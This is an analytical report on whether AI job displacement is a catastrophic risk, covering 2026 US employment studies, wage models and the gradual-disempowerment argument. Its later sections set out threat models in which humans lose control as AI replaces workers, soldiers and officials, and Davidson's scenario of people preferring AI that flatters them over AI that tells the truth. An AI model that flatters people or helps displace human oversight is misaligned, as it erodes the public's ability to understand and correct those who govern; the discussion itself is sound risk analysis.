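The link between unemployment and the Nazi vote in Germany was also less direct than people often suppose. In a 2008 paper comparing districts, the political scientist Gary King and his colleagues concluded that unemployed Germans turned mainly to the Communists. The Nazis did especially well among shopkeepers, small farmers and other self-employed people, who had become poorer in the Depression but were at little risk of unemployment. In 2021, Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found that the Nazi vote was higher in areas that suffered more from the government's spending cuts and tax rises.

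Researchers who compare places within Germany can hold constant many things that affected all Germans, such as the peace treaty and the national press, and then estimate how many votes a local economic shock moved. Because the ballot was secret, they have to infer who voted for whom from district totals. A study of 28 countries avoids relying on Germany alone, but 28 is a small sample when the countries differ in so many ways.

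None of these methods covers the later steps, from Nazi votes to Hitler's appointment and then to war. The Nazi vote had already fallen to 33% by November 1932. Hitler became chancellor two months later because President Hindenburg appointed him, encouraged by conservative politicians who thought they could control him. By the time Germany invaded Poland in 1939, German unemployment had almost disappeared. The United States had a comparable slump and elected Franklin Roosevelt. Unemployment probably contributed to the war by helping the Nazis gain power, but nobody can measure how much, because there is no version of the 1930s without the Depression to compare.

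More recent evidence concerns much milder effects. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that American districts exposed to Chinese imports became more polarised and more likely to elect Republicans to Congress. These changes were part of ordinary democratic politics, even if they had large consequences. Digital Planet expects AI job losses to have "explosive political and regulatory consequences", but its evidence is that the states most vulnerable to those losses pass about four times as much AI legislation as the safest ones. The vulnerable states include centres of the technology industry, which would have reasons to legislate about AI even if nobody there feared losing a job.

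It is unclear how well the interwar results apply to AI. De Bromhead and his co-authors measured hard times by whether the economy grew or shrank, but an economy that automated its offices might be growing quickly. The people at risk would also be better educated and often live in rich cities. Still, the German shopkeepers are a reason not to look only at the unemployed. Claims handlers who keep their jobs on lower pay, and expect things to get worse, could affect elections more than those who have already lost their jobs.

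Even a very small increase in the chance of war would dominate the estimate of harm. The Second World War killed around 70 million people. If mass displacement raised the probability of a war on that scale by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected toll would be 70,000 deaths, more than the first-year deaths in the fastest Tufts scenario. No study of past elections can show whether the increase would be zero, a tenth of a point or ten points. An assessor could reasonably include the political path as a threat model, but shouldn't present any number for it as a finding.

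### Measured against the thresholds

If lost pay counts as economic damage, job displacement quite easily reaches the developers' financial thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's example of tens of billions of dollars is below even the corrected loss under slow adoption. Reaching OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" would take roughly the first-year loss in the middle estimate, or a smaller loss that lasts. Sullivan and von Wachter estimate that the average worker in their study lost about $200,000 in lifetime earnings, so one million such workers would lose about $200 billion.

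Deaths from layoffs can also reach the lower thresholds. At the Pennsylvania rates, dismissing 17,000 to 33,000 workers would lead to 50 extra deaths within a year, about the number in California's law and in OpenAI's legal framework. One very large employer could dismiss that many people in a day. California's definition would still exclude the layoffs because it requires a different kind of conduct, and nobody could identify which 50 deaths the layoffs had caused. Reaching OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" of deaths would take one or two million displaced workers, or several million if they were young.

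The extra deaths among displaced workers are a harm even if total deaths fall at the same time. A developer assessing a chemical attack wouldn't subtract the road deaths avoided because frightened people stayed at home. The net figure matters for a different decision, when a government is considering whether a recession is worth preventing at a given cost.

The thresholds for a global catastrophe are much higher. The middle Tufts estimate implies 14,000 to 28,000 extra deaths in a year, just inside the range of 10,000 to 10 million where Bostrom and Ćirković left open whether an event counts as a global catastrophe. Even if all 151 million jobs in the index disappeared, the same rates would give at most about 450,000 extra deaths in the first year. Lost pay could reach Bostrom and Ćirković's upper threshold of $10 trillion in about 13 years if 9.3 million people never worked again, but it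 would take around 90 years if they found new jobs paying 15% less. Past job losses come close to 10 million deaths only if the count includes deaths from a war they helped cause.

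## What US employment data and forecasts show by late 2026

A harm that is large enough for a catastrophic-risk assessment may still be too unlikely to include. As of late 2026, US statistics show no wave of unemployment from AI. Several studies find that fewer young people are entering the office jobs that AI can do, but researchers disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

Layoffs are unusually rare. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Employers dismissed 1.6 million people in September, about 1% of all employees. But hiring has stagnated, and Goldman Sachs economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. If AI is already displacing people, most of them are probably job seekers who were not hired.

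### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that used ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

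Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%.

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. This is evidence against a general slump, which in insurance, for example, should have hurt claims handlers aged 45 as well as those aged 23. The youngest workers did badly mainly in jobs where people use Claude to do whole tasks, not in jobs where they mostly use it as an assistant. Young people in exposed jobs also became less likely to leave them, so the whole shortfall comes from reduced hiring.

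Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to have shown that AI caused any of this, and their ADP sample leans towards large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the government's American Community Survey, it fell only about 2 points behind, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

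Administrative records give more support. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, matches workers to employers and compares industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but held steady in less exposed ones. Again, the main cause was a fall in hiring.

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, looked at degree subjects instead. They measured each subject's exposure to AI by the occupations its graduates entered before chatbots became common. For new graduates in the most exposed subjects, they found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found little change in base pay within exposed jobs. These findings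 can both be true if graduates who get exposed jobs, such as claims handling, earn what their predecessors did, while others take lower-paid work, such as jobs in shops.

The Budget Lab at Yale University reached a less alarming conclusion using a broader measure, how fast the mix of occupations across the whole economy was changing. If AI were automating the most exposed jobs at scale, the share of workers in those jobs should shrink. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers reported broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

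These results conflict less than they seem. In the ADP data, the exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, and that age group made up less than a tenth of the sample. A gap of 21 percentage points in those occupations therefore comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs. A gap that small could easily go undetected in economy-wide measures, and it is far from mass unemployment.

### The missing office jobs and their possible causes

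The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a larger estimate in November. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the researchers' definition, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

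The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued. That may be too generous, because the working-age population has stopped growing, as Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's own economist, points out in *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*. Still, a shortage of people can't be the whole explanation, because other employers found 4.4 million workers.

Higher interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms usually hire less when borrowing is expensive. But when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate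 the effect on offices. The Census paper estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment, which would still leave a fall of at least about 9%.

Firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal may therefore explain 13 of those 30 points, but not the other 17. Nor would a simple correction explain the 1.5 million missing jobs, because it would have returned employment to the old trend rather than taken it well below. Firms can overcorrect, though, especially if the people they hired stayed longer than expected.

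Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared, which would mean the original gap overstates AI's effect. But if AI is best at what colleges teach, as it may be, the comparison removes part of its real effect.

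The timing also casts doubt on AI as the only cause. The Census paper finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when the technology was still weak. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched or beat professionals on only 13.7% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval test. Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected better models, while others may have had different reasons.

Companies may also blame AI for ordinary cuts. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were eliminating. This is a good reason to distrust employers' announcements, but not the payroll studies, which don't rely on employers' explanations. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 layoffs in 2025,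 roughly 0.3% of a year's layoffs at September's rate, and even that count may be too high.

AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of young people, but no study has isolated how much. The best evidence for AI's role is that the gap kept growing through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked.

### How hiring can fall without raising unemployment

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers, of whom 15% leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If it stops replacing them, it will have about 610 after three years, without having dismissed anyone or caused anyone to claim benefits.

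The people who would have filled those jobs may not appear in the unemployment rate either. To count as unemployed in the United States, a person without work generally has to have looked for it in the past four weeks. Take 1,000 recent graduates, of whom 900 have jobs, 50 are searching and 50 are doing neither. Firms then hire 60 fewer of them. The unemployment rate depends on what those 60 do next:

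| | Before | All 60 keep searching | 30 take other work, 30 stop searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 900 | 840 | 870 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 110 | 50 |
| Outside the labour force | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 11.6% | 5.4% |

In the last column, 60 people have not started the career they otherwise would have, and the unemployment rate has risen by a tenth of a point. If the 30 who stopped searching still want a job, a broader measure that includes them is 8.4%. No measure of unemployment includes the 30 who now wait tables.

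Fairlie and Wu applied a broader measure of unemployment to the government's monthly household survey. They looked at graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026, because unemployment in this group normally peaks in summer. Counting people who wanted work but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate. But neither the official rate nor the broader one rose significantly compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees.

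That is evidence against a large hidden pool of graduates who have given up looking for work, though the survey reaches few people in any one age group and could miss a moderate increase. It also can't rule out that graduates are settling for worse jobs, as the findings on degree subjects suggest, but that shift looks small so far. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than after the 2007–2009 recession. The institute doesn't think AI exposure is driving the weakness in the labour market for recent graduates.

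An ageing population also hides displacement. If the workforce isn't growing, unemployment doesn't have to rise even when the economy creates very few jobs.

All this makes the unemployment rate a less reliable warning sign than it appeared under Anthropic's early-warning criterion. The rate might also rise late and suddenly. Lichtenberg notes that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. Goldman's economists expect AI to follow this pattern, with little disruption while the economy is healthy and much more in the next downturn. If they are right, record-low benefit claims while the economy is growing are weak evidence about AI's effects in a recession. Hiring rates for people under 25 would be a more useful signal, though they also fall in ordinary slowdowns.

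### Fast models and slow offices

The abilities of AI models are changing much faster than the employment figures. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would reach about 270 hours within a year, or nearly seven working weeks.

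Those are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also tried some tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse. When it asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A claims department needs both kinds of work, because software can check whether a payment matches the policy but not whether a bereaved customer got a fair hearing.

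The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best system produced acceptable work for 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

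The top-scoring system, Claude Fable 5, had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals, and finished only 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score to 14.6%, still far above the second-place score of 8.3%. Clients would have rejected more than four fifths of the work, but the share they would have accepted rose more than sixfold in nine months.

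Models score higher on office tasks at one research group, Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on work that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. An employer may not save 65% of a salary by using them, since someone still has to find and fix what they got wrong.

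AI use at work is common but often shallow. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 that found close to half of US workers using AI on the job. But Anthropic's measure of exposure, which counts only tasks people actually use Claude for, averages 14% across occupations.

One explanation for this gap, from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is that AI is a "normal technology", which changes the economy only as fast as people and organisations can change. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich. The meat, which is the core tasks, shrinks as AI takes them over, while the bun, which is checking and supervision, grows. On this view, a claims handler spends less time writing letters and more time checking them. The writer Richard Hanania adds that managers have reasons to keep staff that are unrelated to output,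 such as liking to have people to boss around and not wanting to feel guilty about cutting jobs.

This fits the low layoff rate very well but the hiring figures less well, since a manager who is unwilling to dismiss anyone can still leave a vacancy open without much guilt.

The main reply is that AI agents may need less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. Factories that switched from steam to electricity had to move their machines, but an agent can use the email, forms and claims software an insurer already has. The insurer could try it on one type of claim next week and extend it if it works. Agents can also do some of the checking. In the Remote Labor Index, the systems improved partly because one agent inspected another's work and sent it back for correction. New firms also don't have old habits to change, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite early evidence that start-ups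 built around AI are leaner and employ more senior people.

But the insurer would still have to answer to regulators, and to customers whose claims it had wrongly refused. It may keep human checks until it has a year or two of evidence that the agents are reliable. Agents could therefore shorten adoption from decades to years without making it instant. Whether adoption takes two years or fifteen matters more to workers than almost anything else in this debate, because most of a workforce can retire or retrain in fifteen years.

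### Forecasts and how they have fared

Forecasts for the next decade differ widely. In 2025, Amodei predicted 10–20% unemployment within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, around 15 million people, during the transition, but gives no date. The bank's economists expect the larger effects to begin after 2027.

Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to change occupation over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. But only about one in seven of those workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, so many could find the change difficult even if the total number of jobs grows.

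In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is "reasonably confident (not 100% sure)" that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defines as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–2013 but longer-lasting. He expects a long series of separate disruptions, some fast, spread over years and probably decades. Many would bring lower wages and costly career changes. He also thinks recessions will remain the main cause of high unemployment.

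Company leaders disagree as much as economists do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, calls talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". He would benefit if people believed him, but Amodei's company might also benefit if investors believed its product could replace half of all junior staff.

Some earlier forecasts can already be checked. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates might face the highest graduate unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu found no such spike. Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Amodei's forecast has about three and a half years left, but unemployment moved no closer to 10% in the first year and a half.

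Forecasts of what AI can do have tended to err in the other direction. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours came from a harder set of tasks.

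People have recently underestimated what AI models can do and overestimated their effect on jobs. A forecaster who noticed only the first error would have predicted a wave of layoffs in 2026, while one who noticed only the second might dismiss the risk just as the models become capable enough to affect employment. Neither record shows how long it will take for models that can do a job to displace the workers who do it, and the disagreement about 2030 is about the length of that delay.

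### How probable is probable enough?

None of these forecasts gives a probability of a severe shock by 2030. Developers can still include the subject in a risk report, because estimating that probability is part of the assessment. Anthropic included automated R&D despite a lack of consensus, and in February rated it a very low risk.

Anthropic rates the risk from known weapons as very low after accounting for its filters and other safeguards, and the risk would be higher without them. The equivalent for jobs is the chance of a severe shock that unemployment insurance and other existing support fail to contain. That chance is lower than the chance of 10% unemployment, but perhaps not by much, because many benefit systems are weak.

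One way to set a minimum probability is to ask when an assessment would be worth its cost. Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on it, and a year of 10% unemployment would cost workers about $485 billion in pay. Suppose also that better warning would let governments avoid a thousandth of that loss, or $485 million. The assessment would then pay for itself if the chance of such a year were about 1%. Berger's confidence that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment might translate to 90%, which would still leave a 10% chance of something worse than this example, ten times the minimum.

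A low minimum would also let in many other harms, more than a developer can assess well. The developer would have to rank them by how much its own information adds to what others know. Goldman and the Census Bureau can already count hires and layoffs, but they can't test unreleased models.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the assessment would prevent a thousandth of the harm. If governments ignored it and it prevented only a hundred-thousandth, it would save $4.85 million, which is less than it would cost, even if the shock were certain. A developer deciding whether to write such a report should therefore focus less on whether the chance of a shock is 2% or 20% than on which officials would use the report and what they could do with a few months' notice.

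## Whether the end of human work could cost people control for good

The strongest argument for treating labour market disruption as a catastrophic risk is about what could happen if AI did nearly all the work. Most forecasts about AI and jobs instead cover how many people will lose work and how soon.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the hypothesis that humans could lose control of society step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They think governments and markets serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can easily overlook how much that need protects them, because nobody has ever lived in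 a society without it.

### From jobs to control in five steps

The part of the argument that concerns work has five steps:

1. AI does most work more cheaply than people can. This assumes that AI overcomes its remaining weaknesses, including in physical work, and that competition pushes firms to use it.
2. Labour's share of income falls. In the United States, that share has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. The step assumes that displaced workers don't find enough new work that AI can't do.
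3. States and firms depend less on people. Governments live on taxes from AI profits, and AI takes over much of the work of police, soldiers and officials. This assumes that governments allow it to, since a state with a human army still needs people.
4. People lose the means to correct institutions. Strikes stop hurting employers, the police can predict and prevent protests, and elections continue but decide less. This assumes that legal rights depend partly on economic and physical leverage.
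5. The loss becomes permanent. This assumes that no later reform, crisis or revolt gives people their influence back.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five would be about 17%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, but even a 3% chance of people permanently losing control would be high.

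Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends.

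Jess Whittlestone drew on this paper when she suggested that job displacement might itself be an extreme risk. She adds that the usual remedies address only part of the problem. A universal basic income would give people without jobs money to live on, but not power. She suggests that societies might reserve some jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure for humans. This makes more sense as a way to keep humans in control than as a way to relieve hardship, since salaries from other jobs would relieve hardship just as well.

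### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future state that lives on AI profits with one that lives on oil. In their view, governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the hold of those in power. A government that sells oil has much less reason to build schools than one that taxes wages, and many oil-rich countries have stayed poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse.

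Their own examples show that the curse isn't automatic. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Norway saved its oil money in a public fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

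Drago and Laine cite two studies that help explain the differences. One found that Gulf rulers, including Oman's, built welfare states when they faced credible threats of revolt. The other found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly strong democracies did not. The second finding is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which would already have institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's when powerful AI arrived.

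Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a stronger curse than oil. Oil states still need people to work the wells, guard the palace and run the ministries, and their rulers know the oil may run out. AI could do those jobs and wouldn't run out. Autonomous drones and constant surveillance could also make a revolt hopeless. The reply is persuasive for autocracies, where the threat of revolt is often the only protection people have. It is weaker for democracies, because voters could refuse to hand the army over to machines while their votes still count.

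### The wage ceiling

The economic part of the argument rests on a limit on wages. If AI is a perfect substitute for a worker, meaning an employer gets the same result from either, her wage can't stay above the cost of having AI do the same work.

Suppose a claims handler earns $30 an hour and settles one claim an hour, while AI running on a large computer settles 20. If the computer costs $600 an hour to rent, a claim costs the insurer $30 either way. If the rent falls to $60 an hour, AI settles a claim for $3, and no insurer will pay the handler more than $3 an hour, or about $6,000 a year, even though she is as good at her job as before.

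Scarce computing power can raise that ceiling. Suppose drug companies would pay $2,000 an hour to use the same computer to find new medicines. An insurer would have to match that price, so AI would cost $100 per claim and the handler could earn up to $100 an hour. This is how economists hope comparative advantage will work, with the computer used to find medicines and the handler processing claims.

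But high rents also encourage firms to build more computers. If they built so many that the next customer would pay only $20 an hour, a claim settled by AI would cost $1. The handler would still have a comparative advantage in claims and might have a job, but at $1 an hour. Like Amodei, Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage.

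Restrepo's long-run model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, measured by what that computing power could earn elsewhere. That value could be high. In the model, average wages end up higher than before such AI existed, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because total output grows much faster than pay. A collapse in labour's share therefore needn't make workers poor, so the argument that people would lose power has to hold even if workers are well paid.

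The ceiling also fails for jobs that people want a human to do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that with enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even once machines can do everything. Drago and Laine object that parents may want human teachers without anyone having a reason to fund the schools. That objection depends on who has money, since parents with a good income from shares could pay for the teachers themselves.

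### Scenarios for wages

Korinek and Suh break work down into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. AI takes over the easiest tasks first. Wages then depend on a race: automation leaves more people competing for the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings makes those tasks more valuable. The two economists simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What AI automates | What happens to wages |
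|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady share of tasks each period, with some always left | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse much sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of hard ones left | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

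The result depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, AI eventually passes it and wages collapse. If the difficulty has no limit and enough hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. One reader of Whittlestone's post argued for the second view, saying that reading wasn't a human skill 10,000 years ago and that AI will help people do things nobody can now imagine. Korinek and Suh would answer that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If AI can do each of those, the new job won't protect workers from automation.

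Even a collapse in wages wouldn't show that the loss was permanent, because wages recover in the early-burst scenario. Rising wages don't rule out a later collapse either. At low levels of automation, further automation can raise pay by making the economy more productive, and wages fall only once machines have taken over most tasks. The long-run outlook is better in the 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues for Anthropic, where wages typically rise once investors have had time to build enough machines. But its scenarios end in 2030, when people still do plenty of the work.

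Barnett guesses there is about a one-in-three chance of human wages falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. The guess assumes AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work, and a shortage of something essential that investment can't quickly supply.

His argument uses a standard formula for output, written here with illustrative exponents as A × L^0.6 × K^0.3. A is the level of technology, L is all labour (human and AI), and K is capital such as factories and roads. The exponents add up to less than 1 because output also depends on land, which is in fixed supply. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to A × K^0.3 ÷ L^0.4. If AI multiplied the labour supply by 1,000 while capital and technology stayed the same, wages would fall by 94%. If capital also grew 1,000-fold, wages would fall by half,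 and doubling the level of technology would return them to their original level.

Over the next few decades, most of the danger comes from AI workers multiplying faster than factories and power stations. Scarce land matters more later. Barnett expects innovation to slow eventually, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is physically absurd. This is a good reason to expect a limit someday, but it gives little reason to expect one by 2045. He also stresses that his estimate concerns wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity.

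### If citizens own the capital

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Life after work* (2025) that full automation would make most people much richer even as wages collapse. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They point out that as countries became richer, they spent a growing share of national income on social programmes, from under 10% a century ago to 15–35% in developed countries today. They calculate that if US output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the state could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. That would cost around $40 trillion, which is more than the whole US economy now produces but only about an eighth of the output of an economy ten times larger.

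They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. Qatar is a good example of a small group living well on other people's work. But it is also a hereditary monarchy whose citizens have little say over the government, so it is a reasonable example of relative disempowerment too.

The researcher Tom Davidson makes a more careful version of the ownership objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages heavily and give the money to humans. He finds little in Kulveit and colleagues' paper to explain why AI systems would come to own capital themselves, which is a gap in their argument.

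They do warn that owning capital may not be enough when an economy changes quickly, citing Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family spends some of its investment returns, so its wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 15%. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches that rate of economic growth in 2030. After 20 years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by more than four fifths.

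Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on dividends has no other income if their shares are taken. Many people also own very little. Davidson himself expects ownership to become highly concentrated, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that without redistribution a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, would probably capture most of the gains.

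The ownership objection is therefore a strong reply to the claim that AI systems will end up with everything. But it offers much less reassurance to people who own almost nothing, whose incomes would depend on political decisions.

### Votes without wages

In most democracies, a citizen doesn't need a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on this to answer the worry about disempowerment, arguing that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), standard political theories also predict that workers harmed by new technology will demand more public spending and vote for parties that promise it. If AI put most voters out of work, those parties ought to win easily.

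Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue but have less and less influence on what governments do. Politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would struggle to understand the resulting laws. Governments would also have less to lose by ignoring voters. They argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, so those rights may not last once that need is gone.

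This is a plausible account of the past but a less certain prediction, since rights can outlive their original causes. Redistribution might also change how democracy works. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that people living on a basic income might become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to favour their group. They would still have votes, but each group would depend on winning the next argument over government payments.

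Pensioners are a good test because they live without wages and most will never work again. Even so, few politicians in rich countries dare to cut their pensions. Barnett and colleagues cite social spending on the elderly as part of their evidence that rich societies look after people whose work they don't need.

But pensioners live among workers. Their children pay taxes, and most workers expect to be pensioners one day and want the system to last. Many pensioners can also say that they paid for their pensions. A generation that had never worked would have votes but none of these other advantages. The example shows that a person can keep political influence without working, but not whether a whole population could.

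Who staffs the police and the army may be the more important test. A government that lost its income tax revenue but still relied on human soldiers would have to worry that they might refuse to fire on their neighbours. If machines replaced soldiers and police, voters would have much less protection against a government that ignored an election.

### Aligned AI and concentrated power

AI systems that reliably do what people want might prevent all this. Davidson imagines the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies with truthful assistants that warn them when their choices are leading to disaster. He doesn't see why those few dozen people would compete so recklessly that they all lost power. He thinks it could even be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is wiser and less selfish than humans. He estimates that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is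 about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that society can drift away from what people want even if each AI system follows its instructions. Each system serves the organisation that uses it, such as an insurer or a ministry. If every organisation automates because its rivals do, most people could lose their influence without any system disobeying anyone.

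That answer is convincing about most people, but it doesn't explain how the leaders lose control too. Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the hypothesis is more useful. He imagines people choosing AI that flatters them over AI that tells them the truth, and adopting beliefs that justify giving more and more resources to AI. The few who resist are left controlling less and less of the economy. He finds this more plausible than he expected, though still less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

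It would make little difference to the claims handler whether AI systems or 50 billionaires ran the country without her. Davidson's objection is about who ends up in control, and it may affect which safeguards would help, but nearly everyone else would still be harmed. The economist Carvalho has a similar worry. His paper *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) describes a radical concentration of the economy that breaks democratic institutions, which he treats as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

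### Would the loss be permanent?

The claim that people would lose control permanently is the hardest part of the argument to defend. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. A bad government that people could still remove after 30 years wouldn't qualify.

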